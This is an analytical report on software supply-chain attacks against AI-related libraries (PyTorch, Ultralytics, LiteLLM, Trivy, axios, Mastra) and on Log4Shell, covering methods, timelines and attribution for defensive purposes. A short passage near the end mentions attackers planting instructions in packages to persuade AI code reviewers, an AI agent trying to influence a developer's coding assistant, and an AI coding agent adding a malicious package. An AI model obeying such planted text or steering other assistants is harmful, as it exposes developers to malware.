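Demir could stop the pull request to myNetwork because the AI agent had to submit its code to the project for review. An attacker who hijacks a release avoids that review, because developers install most software from a registry and seldom compare it with the public source code. The attacker only needs to be able to publish to the registry or change what the build pipeline publishes.

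Attackers have hijacked releases of several widely used AI libraries. PyTorch trains neural networks, Ultralytics makes the YOLO object detectors, and LiteLLM passes requests from programs to language models. The attackers got in a different way each time, and they got into LiteLLM twice.

### PyTorch: the right name in the wrong registry

PyTorch publishes an experimental "nightly" build every day alongside its stable releases. In December 2022 the nightly build depended on torchtriton, a package containing a compiler for GPU code (unrelated to NVIDIA's Triton server). The PyTorch team hosted torchtriton on its own package index and had not registered the name on PyPI.

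Someone outside PyTorch registered the name torchtriton on PyPI. When users installed the nightly build with pip, Python's standard installer, it searched both PyTorch's own index and PyPI. If both offered a torchtriton, pip took the one on PyPI, as PyTorch explained in its notice to users. Anyone who installed the nightly build on Linux with pip from 25 to 30 December got the stranger's package along with the genuine PyTorch. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, classes the case as dependency confusion, in which a public package takes the name of a dependency that a project keeps somewhere else. Unlike typosquatting, the attack used the correct package name and did not rely on a user's mistake.

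The package contained a program that collected the names of the computer and its user, and the environment variables, settings that often include passwords and access keys. It also copied the user's SSH keys and up to 1,000 files smaller than 99,999 bytes from the home directory. It sent everything to the attacker inside encrypted DNS queries, the lookups that computers make to find internet addresses.

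The program ran only when other code loaded the Triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default, so many people who installed the package probably lost nothing. Users of the stable version were not at risk. PyTorch learned of the package at about 16:40 GMT on 30 December. In its notice, it did not say who discovered the package or how many times it was downloaded. The team withdrew the affected nightly builds, renamed the dependency, and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat of the attack.

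According to Wiz (2022), a cloud-security company, the package's creator denied malicious intent and said all the collected data had been deleted. Outsiders cannot check this. Someone who only wanted to prove that the method worked could have recorded that the program had run, without copying anyone's SSH keys.

### Ultralytics: a clean repository and a poisoned build

On 4 December 2024 a harmful version of the Ultralytics library, 8.3.41, appeared on PyPI. It downloaded XMRig, a program that uses the victim's processor to mine cryptocurrency. Versions 8.3.42, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 were harmful too. Schneier (2024), in *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack*, quotes a summary that puts downloads at almost 60 million, but that figure covers the whole library, not just the harmful versions.

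Ultralytics built its releases with GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's automated tasks, called workflows. According to the summary that Schneier quotes, the break-in resulted from a previously reported script injection. In a script injection, a workflow takes text that an outsider controls, such as the title of a pull request, and runs part of it as a command. The outsider doesn't need a maintainer's approval, because the workflow starts before anyone decides whether to accept the submission.

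PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) gives the best account of what followed. Ultralytics used Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI gives one named workflow a short-lived credential to publish releases. These releases can carry an attestation, a signed record of the workflow that published them. The attestations showed that the first harmful releases came from the project's own workflow, so the harmful code was either in the public source or added during the build. Investigators found that the attacker had tampered with the build cache, a store of files that workflows reuse to save time.

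The attacker uploaded the second round of releases directly, using an old PyPI token that the workflow could still access. The token was a long-lived credential, probably left over from before the project adopted Trusted Publishing, and nobody had revoked it. The releases had no attestation and matched no activity in the source repository. PyPI's staff could see that something was wrong with them, but the tools people used to install packages did not check.

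Other accounts of the attack differ from PyPI's. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) attributes all four releases to the workflow. Plushcap's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack*, a summary of another company's blog post, states that the first two releases bypassed GitHub Actions. PyPI's account is more reliable because its staff worked from the signed publishing records.

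Schulz and colleagues report that the harmful packages were available for more than 12 hours. PyPI's analysis does not include the number of people who downloaded them. The only account of who noticed is Plushcap's summary, which credits users who saw unusually high processor use and the automatic abuse detection of Google Colab, a service for running code on remote computers. This is plausible because cryptocurrency mining is hard to hide. The attacker could have used the same access to publish a program that stole credentials or changed a detector's results, and high processor use would not have exposed it.

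### Trivy: a security scanner that leaked credentials

Trivy is an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Thousands of projects run it in their build pipelines. It needs to read much of the build machine, which may include the credentials for publishing a release.

The fullest account of its compromise is Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*, which comes from a security vendor but draws on Aqua's analysis. In late February 2026, attackers exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's repository and stole an access token for one of its automated accounts. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its credentials, but not all at once, and it later acknowledged that the attackers "may have been privy to refreshed tokens".

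On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used still-valid credentials to change the component that runs the Trivy scanner in GitHub workflows. Most projects refer to such a component by a tag, a label that points to a particular version of the code. TeamPCP pointed 76 of the 77 tags at its own code, by Trend Micro's count. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) gives the figure as 75 of 76. Nearly every project that ran the scanner this way therefore began running the attackers' code without changing its own.

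The altered component searched the build machine's memory and files for secrets and sent them to an address that resembled Aqua's. It then ran the scan and printed the results as usual. LiteLLM used Trivy to scan its software, and the scanner could access LiteLLM's token for publishing on PyPI.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM lets programs call many companies' language models through one interface, so an organisation that runs it as a server keeps its API keys for all those companies in one place. LiteLLM had 95 million downloads in the month before the attack, according to NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026).

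At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, attackers published version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM. The project's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they seem to have uploaded it straight to PyPI, bypassing the build pipeline, and that the source code on GitHub was clean. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. The malicious code in the first version ran only when a program loaded the affected part of LiteLLM, but the second included a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so installing the package was enough to trigger the attack (Willison, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, 2026).

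According to Trend Micro, the malware searched for more than 50 kinds of secret, including SSH keys, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, and keys for cloud services and language models. It encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that looked like LiteLLM's. It also tried to spread to other servers through Kubernetes, and it left a backdoor that checked every 50 minutes for another program to run.

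Callum McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, found the LiteLLM malware by accident while testing a plugin for an AI code editor. The plugin had brought in LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. A bug made the malware keep starting copies of itself until they overwhelmed the machine. Trend Micro thinks the malware might otherwise have run unnoticed for days or weeks. The XZ backdoor was also discovered because it used too much processor time.

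FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) records that the owner's account closed the public bug report about the hijacked release as "not planned" while hundreds of bots filled it with junk. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers very probably controlled that account. Anyone who relied on the project's own page for news would have seen a dismissed complaint. However, 13 users reported the release through PyPI's separate button for reporting malware.

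### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

LiteLLM told its users that the packages had been live for about 40 minutes, and Dholakia and Jaff (2026) repeated the figure on the company's behalf in *Security Townhall Updates*. The registry's report, PyPI's *Incident Report: LiteLLM/Telnyx supply-chain attacks* (2026), gives a much longer time, and a timeline from the security company Integrity360 (2026) puts the end later still, at 13:38 UTC.

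| Account | Time from upload to quarantine |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Integrity360 | 2 hours 59 minutes |
| Trend Micro | About 3 hours |

PyPI's figure deserves the most weight because PyPI imposed the quarantine and kept the logs. Its download count also makes the shortest figure, 40 minutes, implausible unless traffic that morning was very unusual. PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads of the two harmful versions. It puts LiteLLM's normal traffic at about 1,700 downloads a minute across all versions, which comes to about 68,000 in 40 minutes. The higher rate implied by NetSPI's monthly total gives about 88,000.

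Over PyPI's 152 minutes the sums work out:

1,700 × 152 ≈ 258,000 downloads of LiteLLM in total

119,000 / 258,000 ≈ 46% of them harmful

PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of installations took the newest version, while the rest had asked for a particular older one. LiteLLM's official container image used a list of exact versions, so people who ran it were not affected. LiteLLM told users to check anything they had installed up to 16:00 UTC, which was more cautious than its headline figure.

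Download counts can overstate the number of victims, because an automated build may download the same package hundreds of times a day and public mirrors copy every release whether or not anyone runs it. SOCRadar (2026), a company that sells threat monitoring, examined the stolen data instead and found more than 2,500 affected organisations and about 434,000 captured files from build pipelines. Of those organisations, 95% appeared in the data before the harmful LiteLLM packages were published, and only about 125 first appeared afterwards. On those figures, the Trivy compromise accounts for most of the victims. LiteLLM's share could be larger, though, because files from build pipelines may not show what the malware took from developers' own laptops.

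### How one theft led to the next

The LiteLLM hijack was one of a series of attacks. According to Trend Micro, TeamPCP released a worm on npm the day after it altered Trivy. The worm used stolen npm tokens to publish harmful versions of every package those tokens controlled, and it infected 28 packages in under a minute. On 22 March the group put harmful Trivy images on Docker Hub, and on 23 March it hijacked KICS, a scanner from another security company, Checkmarx. After LiteLLM, the group hijacked telnyx, another Python package, whose harmful releases were available for 3 hours 42 minutes, according to PyPI.

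Each theft could supply the credentials for another. Suppose that N machines install a harmful release, that a fraction c of them hold a credential for publishing some other package, and that the attackers manage to use a fraction u of those credentials before their owners revoke them. The average number of new hijacks that follow from each one is then

R = N × c × u

If 10,000 machines install the release, one in 100 holds a publishing credential, and the attackers use one in 50 of those, R is 2 and the number of hijacked packages doubles at each step. If owners revoke their credentials before the attackers can use more than one in 200, R is 0.5 and the series dies out. These numbers are invented, and real attackers also have limited time and attention. But N is very large for a popular library, so a small delay in revoking credentials can determine whether the attack spreads.

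The attackers seem to have chosen their targets opportunistically. Trend Micro found that the campaign did not specifically aim at AI infrastructure and reached LiteLLM through the developer tools it used. North Korean groups also attack open-source packages, but the evidence here points to criminals. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Australian police have charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP. Later campaigns have also reached AI packages. LiteLLM's collected incident reports (2026) describe a coordinated attack in May 2026 on more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, one of them the Python library of the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM did not use that library and was not affected.

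### LiteLLM again, October 2026

LiteLLM stopped all releases after the March attack and rebuilt its pipeline, a sensible response to the Trivy theft. According to Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, tests and security scans now ran in isolated environments, and releases had their own repository, separate from the one where the project checked its code. The company also replaced its long-lived PyPI token with Trusted Publishing and began signing its container images. Dholakia and Jaffer's *April Townhall Updates* gave the aims as limiting what each package could reach, keeping fewer secrets in environment variables, avoiding compromised packages and making releases harder to tamper with.

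On 21 October 2026 the rebuilt pipeline published a harmful version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), which the company calls its definitive account, explains how this happened. It corrects guesses in earlier updates, which had traced the first stolen token to the logs of an exposed internal server.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
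| 27 May | A LiteLLM configuration file reaches a public repository with the master key to an internal tool in it. The company removes the file but does not revoke the key |
| 10 October | The attacker uses the key to enter the tool and takes a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation |
| Week of the attack | LiteLLM relaxes its rule on approving releases so that it can publish fixes faster |
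| 21 October, 11:40 UTC | The pipeline publishes the harmful release |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM finds out |
| 13:23 | The PyPI release is frozen |
| 14:20 | The last harmful container images come down |

The internal tool was an experimental platform for AI agents that wrote code and submitted it as pull requests. This required some access to GitHub, but the tool held a token with all the owner's powers. GitHub normally asks an owner to confirm their identity again before a sensitive change, but not when someone uses such a token.

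The attacker then ran workflows in LiteLLM's repositories to collect more secrets, including two engineers' tokens. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) describes traces of these workflows, so evidence of a break-in was on GitHub 11 days before the hijacked release.

The attacker first tried to make the release repository fetch LiteLLM's code from somewhere else, using proposals and approvals that looked ordinary. The repository's restrictions were too tight for this, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch them off. Normally, an engineer starts a release and a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office approves it. That week, any two engineers could start and approve a release, so the attacker started it as one engineer and approved it as another. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have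 removed the approval rule with the owner's token anyway.

The case for two-person approval in the dispute over fast-glob assumed that accounts are stolen independently. Here, one break-in yielded the tokens of an owner and two engineers, which weakens that case. If a thief who gets one account usually gets the others too, requiring a second approval hardly lowers the risk.

The October malware was much like the March version. It stole data including browser passwords, SSH keys, cloud credentials and logins for AI coding tools, according to PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum. If it could reach a LiteLLM server's database, it also took the keys for every AI company whose models the server used. On Linux and macOS it installed a backdoor. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads and saw the attacker trying stolen Amazon credentials within about four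 and a half hours of the upload, apparently to run AI models at the victims' expense. No affected organisation has publicly confirmed a breach, according to Martin.

### What the first repairs achieved

The repairs closed the route that TeamPCP had used in March. Because there was no long-lived PyPI token for a scanner to leak, the October attacker had to take over the pipeline, which needed more access and left more traces. But whoever held the owner's token could rewrite the pipeline's rules, so every safeguard that existed as a setting on GitHub depended on that one credential. The device in the office was the only safeguard with a physical part, but a setting also controlled whether anyone had to use it.

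The second attack, in October, also compromised the official container images, which had been safe in March because they did not draw on the harmful packages. This time the pipeline built the images from the attacker's code, including the images labelled "latest", which many users fetch automatically. Private images for paying customers were unaffected.

The harmful release in October was available for less time than the one in March, mainly because people reacted faster once they knew about it. Detection was no faster. In March the first report reached PyPI 79 minutes after the upload, and in October LiteLLM found out after slightly less than 80 minutes, after the security company Upwind made the first report. Removal from PyPI then took about 25 minutes, compared with 72 in March.

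LiteLLM also changed its signing process on 15 November and no longer keeps a permanent signing key, according to its incident reports. This protects against key theft, but the October attacker did not need to steal the key because the pipeline signed whatever it built.

Better credential management would have helped more. Aqua replaced its credentials too slowly, Ultralytics left in place an old token it no longer needed, and LiteLLM removed a published key from view without revoking it. Each organisation had a reason to revoke the credentials before the attacker used them. The LiteLLM key worked for 136 days after the company had identified it as exposed.

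### Clean source, genuine registry page, valid signature

Reading the projects' public source code would not have revealed any of these releases, because the harmful code was never in it.

| Release | How it reached users | What an outside check could have found |
|---|---|---|
| torchtriton | A stranger published it under a name that PyTorch had not claimed on PyPI | A publisher who was not PyTorch |
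| Ultralytics, first round | The project's own workflow built it from a poisoned cache | A valid record of the genuine workflow, but contents that did not match the source |
| Ultralytics, second round | The attacker uploaded it with an old token | No record of any workflow |
| LiteLLM, March | The attacker uploaded it with a stolen token | Contents that did not match the source |
| LiteLLM, October | The project's own pipeline built it from the attacker's repository | A valid signature, but contents that did not match the official source |

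Comparing a package with its source would therefore have been the most useful check. After the March attack, the LiteLLM project did this for 20 of its earlier PyPI releases, and all of them matched. Few users could check every package they install this way, because many packages contain compiled code, which can differ between legitimate builds, or generated files that are not in the source, as XZ's archives did.

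A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key, or a particular workflow, approved a file and that nobody has altered it since. The signature on LiteLLM's October release correctly showed that the company's pipeline had signed it and that nobody had changed it afterwards, but not who had started the pipeline or where it had fetched the code. Ultralytics' first harmful releases had the same weakness, since their attestations correctly named the project's workflow. The second round of Ultralytics releases had no attestation, which would have been a useful warning if pip had checked for one. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing only after the March attack, so nobody could have expected an attestation on the March release.

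The page on PyPI was genuine in every case too. PyPI publishes what the holder of a valid credential uploads, without inspecting each release first. People create 700 to 800 new projects there every day, and the registry relies on outside researchers and users to report malicious ones. PyPI now suggests that developers set their installers to ignore releases less than about three days old. That delay would have blocked both LiteLLM releases and probably the Ultralytics ones, but it would have been too short for torchtriton, which was available for about five days. It also works only if someone who doesn't wait installs the package first and notices the problem.

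### Whether military systems use these libraries

PyTorch is on NVIDIA's list of government-ready software, which is direct evidence that it is available for government use. The list does not show which programmes run it, and it covers NVIDIA's own packaged releases, which are very different from the nightly build of December 2022.

The evidence that defence systems use YOLO and LiteLLM is weaker, because it rests on what the software does. YOLO draws boxes around objects in pictures, as the drone-video detector does, and an armed force that offers its staff chatbots from several companies could use a gateway like LiteLLM. Neither fact shows that a fielded system runs them. PyTorch's notice and PyPI's reports on the incidents do not show this either, because they name no victims, military or civilian.

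If the detector's contractor had installed one of these releases, the harm would probably have begun on a developer's laptop or a build server. The Ultralytics miner would mostly have wasted electricity. The two LiteLLM releases would have stolen the credentials for any code and servers the machine could reach, and their backdoors would have let the attackers run more programs on it.

An attacker could have used those keys to change the detector's own code, or sold the access to someone who wanted to do so. Nobody is known to have done either, and the gangs behind these attacks seem to have been after money. A stolen key keeps working until its owner cancels it, so a contractor that deleted the bad package but didn't change its keys would still have been exposed months later.

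## North Korea's campaign against open-source packages

A week after TeamPCP hijacked LiteLLM in March 2026, a different group hijacked axios, a JavaScript library that programs use to send web requests. TeamPCP seems to be a criminal gang, but Google and Microsoft both attribute the axios attack to North Korea. Google has published much of its evidence. Nobody has published comparable evidence about who was behind the XZ Utils backdoor.

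### Four packages, one group

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced on 29 July 2026 that the same group had compromised three other npm packages before axios. The group's many names include Sapphire Sleet, which Microsoft uses, and UNC1069, which Google used until recently. The table draws on AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*.

| Package | Date | How the group got in | Reach |
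|---|---|---|---|
| typo-crypto | March 2025 | Not stated | Few downloads |
| debug and chalk | September 2025 | It deceived a maintainer | About one in 10 cloud environments within two hours |
| axios | March 2026 | It deceived a maintainer | More than 100 million downloads in a normal week |

AWS's announcement first implied that the group had deceived a maintainer in all four cases, and The Record's *North Korean hackers behind major open-source supply chain attacks, Amazon says* repeated this. On 11 August, AWS limited the claim to debug, chalk and axios.

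The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026) describes one way the group tricks people into installing malware. The hackers steal the account of someone the target knows and use it to send an invitation to a fake video meeting, where they play webcam recordings of earlier victims so that the call looks real. They then invent a technical fault and give the target a "fix" that installs the malware. If the target maintains an open-source project, the hackers can use the target's publishing access.

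The harmful file in typo-crypto did nothing until it received a particular input, then downloaded a second program suited to the victim's operating system. AWS does not describe the code in debug and chalk. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) explains the axios attack in detail. The attackers added a dependency to axios that ran a script when it was installed. The script put a backdoor on Windows, macOS or Linux and then tried to delete itself. The backdoor contacted its operators every 60 seconds and let them list files and run commands.

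The harmful axios versions were available for 2 hours and 59 minutes. At 100 million downloads a week, spread evenly, developers and their machines would have downloaded axios about 1.8 million times in that period. As with LiteLLM, that total includes older versions and repeat downloads, so there must have been far fewer victims, but nobody has published a count. The drone-video detector's web interface could easily include axios, and a build server that fetched the newest version that night would have run the backdoor.

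### The evidence for North Korea

The evidence is strongest for axios. Larsen and colleagues found that the backdoor was a new version of WAVESHAPER, which Google had already linked to the group. Both versions contact their operators in the same pattern, use the same uncommon browser identifier and save files in the same folders. Google also saw connections to the attackers' server from a VPN address that the group had used before. The address is weak evidence by itself, because a commercial VPN service has many customers. The shared malware is stronger evidence, unless somebody else had obtained its source code.

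AWS linked axios to typo-crypto through an internet domain registered in 2025. It ties debug and chalk to the group with only medium confidence, citing similar methods, reused code and traces of the attackers' servers. Some of the methods it lists, such as scripts that run on installation, are common among attackers of all kinds. The technical indicators it published all concern typo-crypto, so outsiders cannot easily check the link to debug and chalk.

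The FBI also attributes the group's activity to the North Korean state and says the hackers tried to compromise the open-source supply chain, but this does not establish which packages the group hijacked.

Microsoft (2026) attributes the June 2026 hijack of more than 140 packages belonging to Mastra, a framework for building AI agents, to the group with high confidence. The attackers took over one maintainer's account and made every package depend on an imitation of a popular date library. They had first published a harmless version of the imitation. Microsoft noticed that someone had published a Mastra release by hand, from an anonymous email address, although earlier releases had come from the project's build pipeline. The change did not appear in Mastra's public source code.

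*North Korean Hackers Tied to Rust Supply Chain Attack* (Poireault, 2026) reports that an attacker hijacked three Rust packages in August. One, arrayref, was present in about 75% of the cloud environments that ran Rust programs. The harmful code ran when a developer compiled a project, so it could infect a build server even if nobody used the finished program. The security company Wiz found that the attacker's servers substantially overlapped with those used in the Mastra and axios attacks. Rust's security team quickly removed the harmful versions.

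### PolinRider

Researchers link another campaign, PolinRider, to the hackers behind Contagious Interview, a long-running scheme in which fake recruiters persuade programmers to run harmful code as a job test. *PolinRider*, a tally by the package-scanning company Socket, lists 162 harmful releases of 108 packages up to 30 June 2026. The packages came from four ecosystems: npm, Go modules, Packagist (the registry for PHP) and Chrome extensions.

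The campaign began on GitHub, where the hackers added code to projects whose owners' machines they had infected. OpenSourceMalware's *PolinRider Jumps the Fence to Go, Packagist, npm, PyPI* explains how it spread from there without any change to the malware. npm and PyPI keep their own copy of each release, and a maintainer needs a separate credential to upload one. Go and Packagist take the code straight from the project's repository, so anyone who can change the repository can publish a release. More than 80 of the affected packages were Go modules.

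The separate credential protected Python developers, which matters for AI systems because they rely heavily on Python packages. In June the hackers rewrote several Python projects belonging to one GitHub account, but no harmful release followed on PyPI. In November researchers found a PolinRider program written in Python in 375 repositories, again with no sign that it had reached PyPI, according to The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026). The separate credential protected npm less well, because the malware could also steal npm credentials from a developer's machine. The Hacker News article says the campaign may have begun in February 2025, ten months before Socket's first finding.

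The attackers do not seem to have selected most of their victims. OpenSourceMalware's *PolinRider Caused Dozens of npm, Go, PHP Compromises* examined 20 affected packages, including a weather bot and some coursework. It attributes the spread to malware that used each developer's credentials to add itself to whatever that developer could publish. It also found forged dates on 11 of the 16 Go modules it examined. One change that reached GitHub in June 2026 was dated December 2024. A rule that makes developers wait a few days before installing a new release would not help if it relied on that date. Go's public download service keeps a permanent copy of every version that anyone has requested, so the harmful modules remained available after their repositories had disappeared.

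The PolinRider hackers, whom investigators tie to a state, also tried to get harmful code into projects through the ordinary contribution process. According to OpenSourceMalware's *PolinRider Confirmed Footprint Grows 6.5x Since March*, they sent harmful pull requests to well-known projects, including Microsoft's code editor VS Code and LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications. OpenSourceMalware reports no case of a maintainer accepting one.

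Shared encryption keys and cryptocurrency wallets tie the PolinRider packages closely to one another. The link to North Korea depends on the programs the malware finally installs, such as BeaverTail, which researchers associate with Contagious Interview. A joint advisory in September 2026 from the FBI, the US Defense Department and police in Japan and other countries adds some official support. It describes North Korean hackers who infected at least 30,000 devices through fake job interviews. *North Korean hackers infect thousands of devices across 100 countries* (Greig, 2026) reports that Japanese police found variants of BeaverTail.

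### The rise in attacks and the use of AI

North Korea is one of several contributors to a steep rise in attacks on open-source packages. *Batten Down Your Packages*, Google's review of the period (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), cites Open Source Security Foundation figures showing that researchers identified 1,444% more malicious packages in 2025 than in 2024. Some of that increase may reflect better scanning, and the count gives a package that nobody installs the same weight as a widely used one such as axios. Google's investigators conclude with high confidence that very large campaigns became more common in 2025 and early 2026, and they expect more.

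AWS reports that generative AI has made harmful packages harder to recognise. Analysts used to spot many of them by their broken English, thin documentation or code copied from earlier malware. Attackers can now generate thousands of lines of tidy, well-commented code around a backdoor, with a believable change history and an invented maintainer. They can also vary the code in every copy, which defeats scanners that look for a known pattern. AWS gives no figures on how often this happens and does not say that AI wrote any of the code in the four packages. The PolinRider hackers did well without much variation, reusing keys and wallets for months.

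AI can also help install the malware. AWS describes attackers who register package names that AI coding assistants have made up, then wait for someone to follow the assistant's advice. Vanderlee and Carrera cite a report that North Korean hackers uploaded cryptocurrency-themed packages and that an AI coding agent helped add one to a legitimate trading project. AWS expects attackers to hide instructions in packages to convince AI reviewers that the code is safe, much as the agent in the AISI incident tried to influence a developer's coding assistant.

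### Money and military targets

Most of this activity aims to make money. Microsoft describes Sapphire Sleet as a group that mainly steals cryptocurrency and technology for trading it. The malware in Mastra searched for 166 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The FBI puts the group's thefts at more than $400 million in 18 months, and The Record cites reports that North Korea as a whole stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. PolinRider also steals passwords and wallets, though OpenSourceMalware says nobody yet knows the campaign's final purpose.

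None of these accounts names a defence contractor or a government body as a victim. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported Amazon's warning about software that underpins government systems, but the warning does not show that any of those systems were breached. Google helped victims of the axios attack in at least 15 industries and 13 countries but did not name the industries, so the victims could include defence firms.

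The attacks show that hackers working for a state could repeatedly take control of packages that very large numbers of organisations install, and then pick out the valuable machines. In the Mastra attack, the malware sent back a list of each computer's installed programs, and Microsoft then saw the operators give themselves deeper, lasting access to high-value targets. The same list could help a thief find a cryptocurrency company or a spy find a missile contractor. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says that North Korean state hackers use open-source registries mainly as a way into companies, unlike criminals who steal whatever they find.

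There is much less evidence that the hackers want to attack military targets. Nothing published shows that they chose one in either campaign, and a group that must earn money has reason to prefer a currency exchange. But North Korea has spied on defence firms by other means. SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Target Open Source Developers in Supply Chain Attacks* reports that the operation behind PolinRider shares tactics with Operation Dream Job, which used false job offers to get into aerospace and defence companies. If the hackers found that they had infected a weapons contractor, they could pass the access to the country's spies with very little effort. This is conjecture, since no investigator has documented such a transfer from a hijacked package.

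### Three hours or two years

The hijackers of axios had about three hours before the registry removed their malicious releases. The XZ Utils attacker, known as Jia Tan, took more than two years to prepare a backdoor that could be used only with one key. According to AWS, the attackers in both cases exploited a reputation when it gave them the most access. The comparison is rather loose, because Jia Tan built that reputation through real work, while the axios hackers took it from an honest maintainer.

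North Korean hackers can also work patiently and aim narrowly. The FBI knows of cases in which they infected a victim and then waited months, or more than a year, for the victim's cryptocurrency wallets to fill up. Vanderlee and Carrera describe another North Korean group that infected a developer's computer at a cryptocurrency company and altered the company's software to steal about $1.4 billion from a single customer. A group with those skills could try the same against a supplier of military software.

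Attacks on open source are conspicuous, and defenders usually discover them much sooner than other supply-chain attacks, according to Vanderlee and Carrera. The two contrast these attacks with a handful of cases, mostly espionage, in which the attackers deliberately limited the number of victims. From June to December 2025, one group controlled the servers that delivered updates for the text editor Notepad++. Another altered the installers of the disk-image program DAEMON Tools, examined the infected machines, and then attacked government and scientific bodies in Belarus and Thailand. Google does not attribute either case to North Korea.

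The public record contains far more noisy attacks than quiet ones partly because noisy attacks are easier to find. If N machines install a harmful release, and each independently has a small chance q of leading somebody to discover it, the chance of discovery is 1 − (1 − q)^N. The same formula gives the chance of a bad component in a long list of dependencies. The table assumes q is one in 100,000.

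| Machines that install the release | Chance that somebody discovers it |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | above 99.9% |

If attackers carried out 100 attacks on a million machines each and another 100 on 20 machines each, investigators would find all of the large attacks and probably none of the small ones. Even after 1,000 small attacks, there would be an 82% chance that the record contained none of them. The value of q is invented, and a defence contractor may watch its machines more closely than most developers do. But a careful attacker lowers q by keeping the code inactive until it reaches a particular machine. A contractor or an armed force that finds such code may also not publish it.

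In March 2025, the hackers who later attacked axios planted a harmful file in the package typo-crypto. The file ran only when it received a special input, and few people downloaded the package. Amazon found it only after the axios attack a year later, by tracing the hackers' servers. Amazon thinks the package was a trial run.

Some monitoring works just as well when an attack has few victims. Microsoft, for example, noticed the Mastra attack from the way someone had published the release. That check would probably have missed the XZ Utils attack, because the attacker was an authorised maintainer who published in the normal way. Amazon traced old attacks through shared servers, which works only against hackers who have also done something conspicuous enough for investigators to notice.

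## Log4Shell: who learns of a flaw before the public

To compromise axios or XZ Utils, an attacker had to get harmful code into a release. A spy who finds a flaw left in a library by mistake doesn't need to insert anything. Log4Shell, a flaw in the logging library Log4j, was in public code for more than eight years before an engineer in China reported it in November 2021. A US government board later worked out who knew about it between the report and the patch.

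### A feature that ran strangers' code

Programs keep logs, which are records of what they do, so that engineers can trace faults. Log4j writes logs for Java programs. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit, and developers have built it into thousands of other packages. The drone-video detector is mostly Python and C++, but its contractor could easily run a Java tool alongside it to store and search the system's logs, and many such tools contained Log4j.

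The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) traces the flaw to a feature that an outsider requested in July 2013. The feature let Log4j look up information on another computer while writing a log entry. The maintainers reviewed the outsider's code and accepted it on 18 July. Nobody has suggested that the contributor meant harm.

Log4j also carried out lookups that it found in the text it was recording, and much of that text comes from strangers. A web server, for instance, may log whatever a visitor types as a user name. An attacker could type a lookup that pointed to their own server, and Log4j would fetch a program from there and run it. The attacker needed no password, and nobody at the target had to click on anything. The US National Vulnerability Database gave the flaw a severity score of 10 out of 10.

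At the Black Hat security conference in 2016, two researchers showed that attackers could use this kind of Java lookup to run their own code. An intelligence service that watched the talk and searched popular libraries for the same feature could have found Log4Shell five years before the public did, though there is no evidence that any service did so.

### Sixteen days

Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, reported the flaw, according to Tech Newsday's *Alibaba Cloud Suspended In China Due To Failure In Reporting Log4j Flaw* (2021). His email to Apache described the problem and included a working demonstration. The dates in the table come from the review board.

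| 2021 | What happened | Who could know of the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November | The engineer emails Apache | Alibaba and Apache |
| 29 November | Apache's developers start to review a fix in a public pull request | Anyone who follows the project closely |
| 1 December | A technology company sees the earliest known exploitation, which lasts two days | Whoever was responsible |
| 5 and 6 December | Apache adds the fix to the public source code and labels a trial release | Anyone who compares the old and new code |
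| 9 December | A Chinese security company posts about the flaw on WeChat, and reports of attacks appear on Twitter | The public |
| 10 December | Apache releases the patched version 2.15.0 and publishes the CVE entry | Anyone with an up-to-date scanner |

The company that saw the first known exploitation thought it was consistent with someone testing the engineer's demonstration, so it may not have been an attack. The board examined classified as well as public information and found no other sign that anyone, including hackers from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, had used the flaw before 9 December. This is better evidence than outsiders usually get, though a spy who had used the flaw against a handful of machines might have left no trace.

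Apache had decided that it could not realistically keep the flaw secret while preparing a fix, because so many people used Log4j. The board thinks it reasonable to suppose that the Chinese security company, or someone connected with it, worked out the flaw from the trial release, but could not confirm this. Open-source projects often face this problem, because a developer who fixes a flaw in public shows attentive readers where it is before most users can install the fix.

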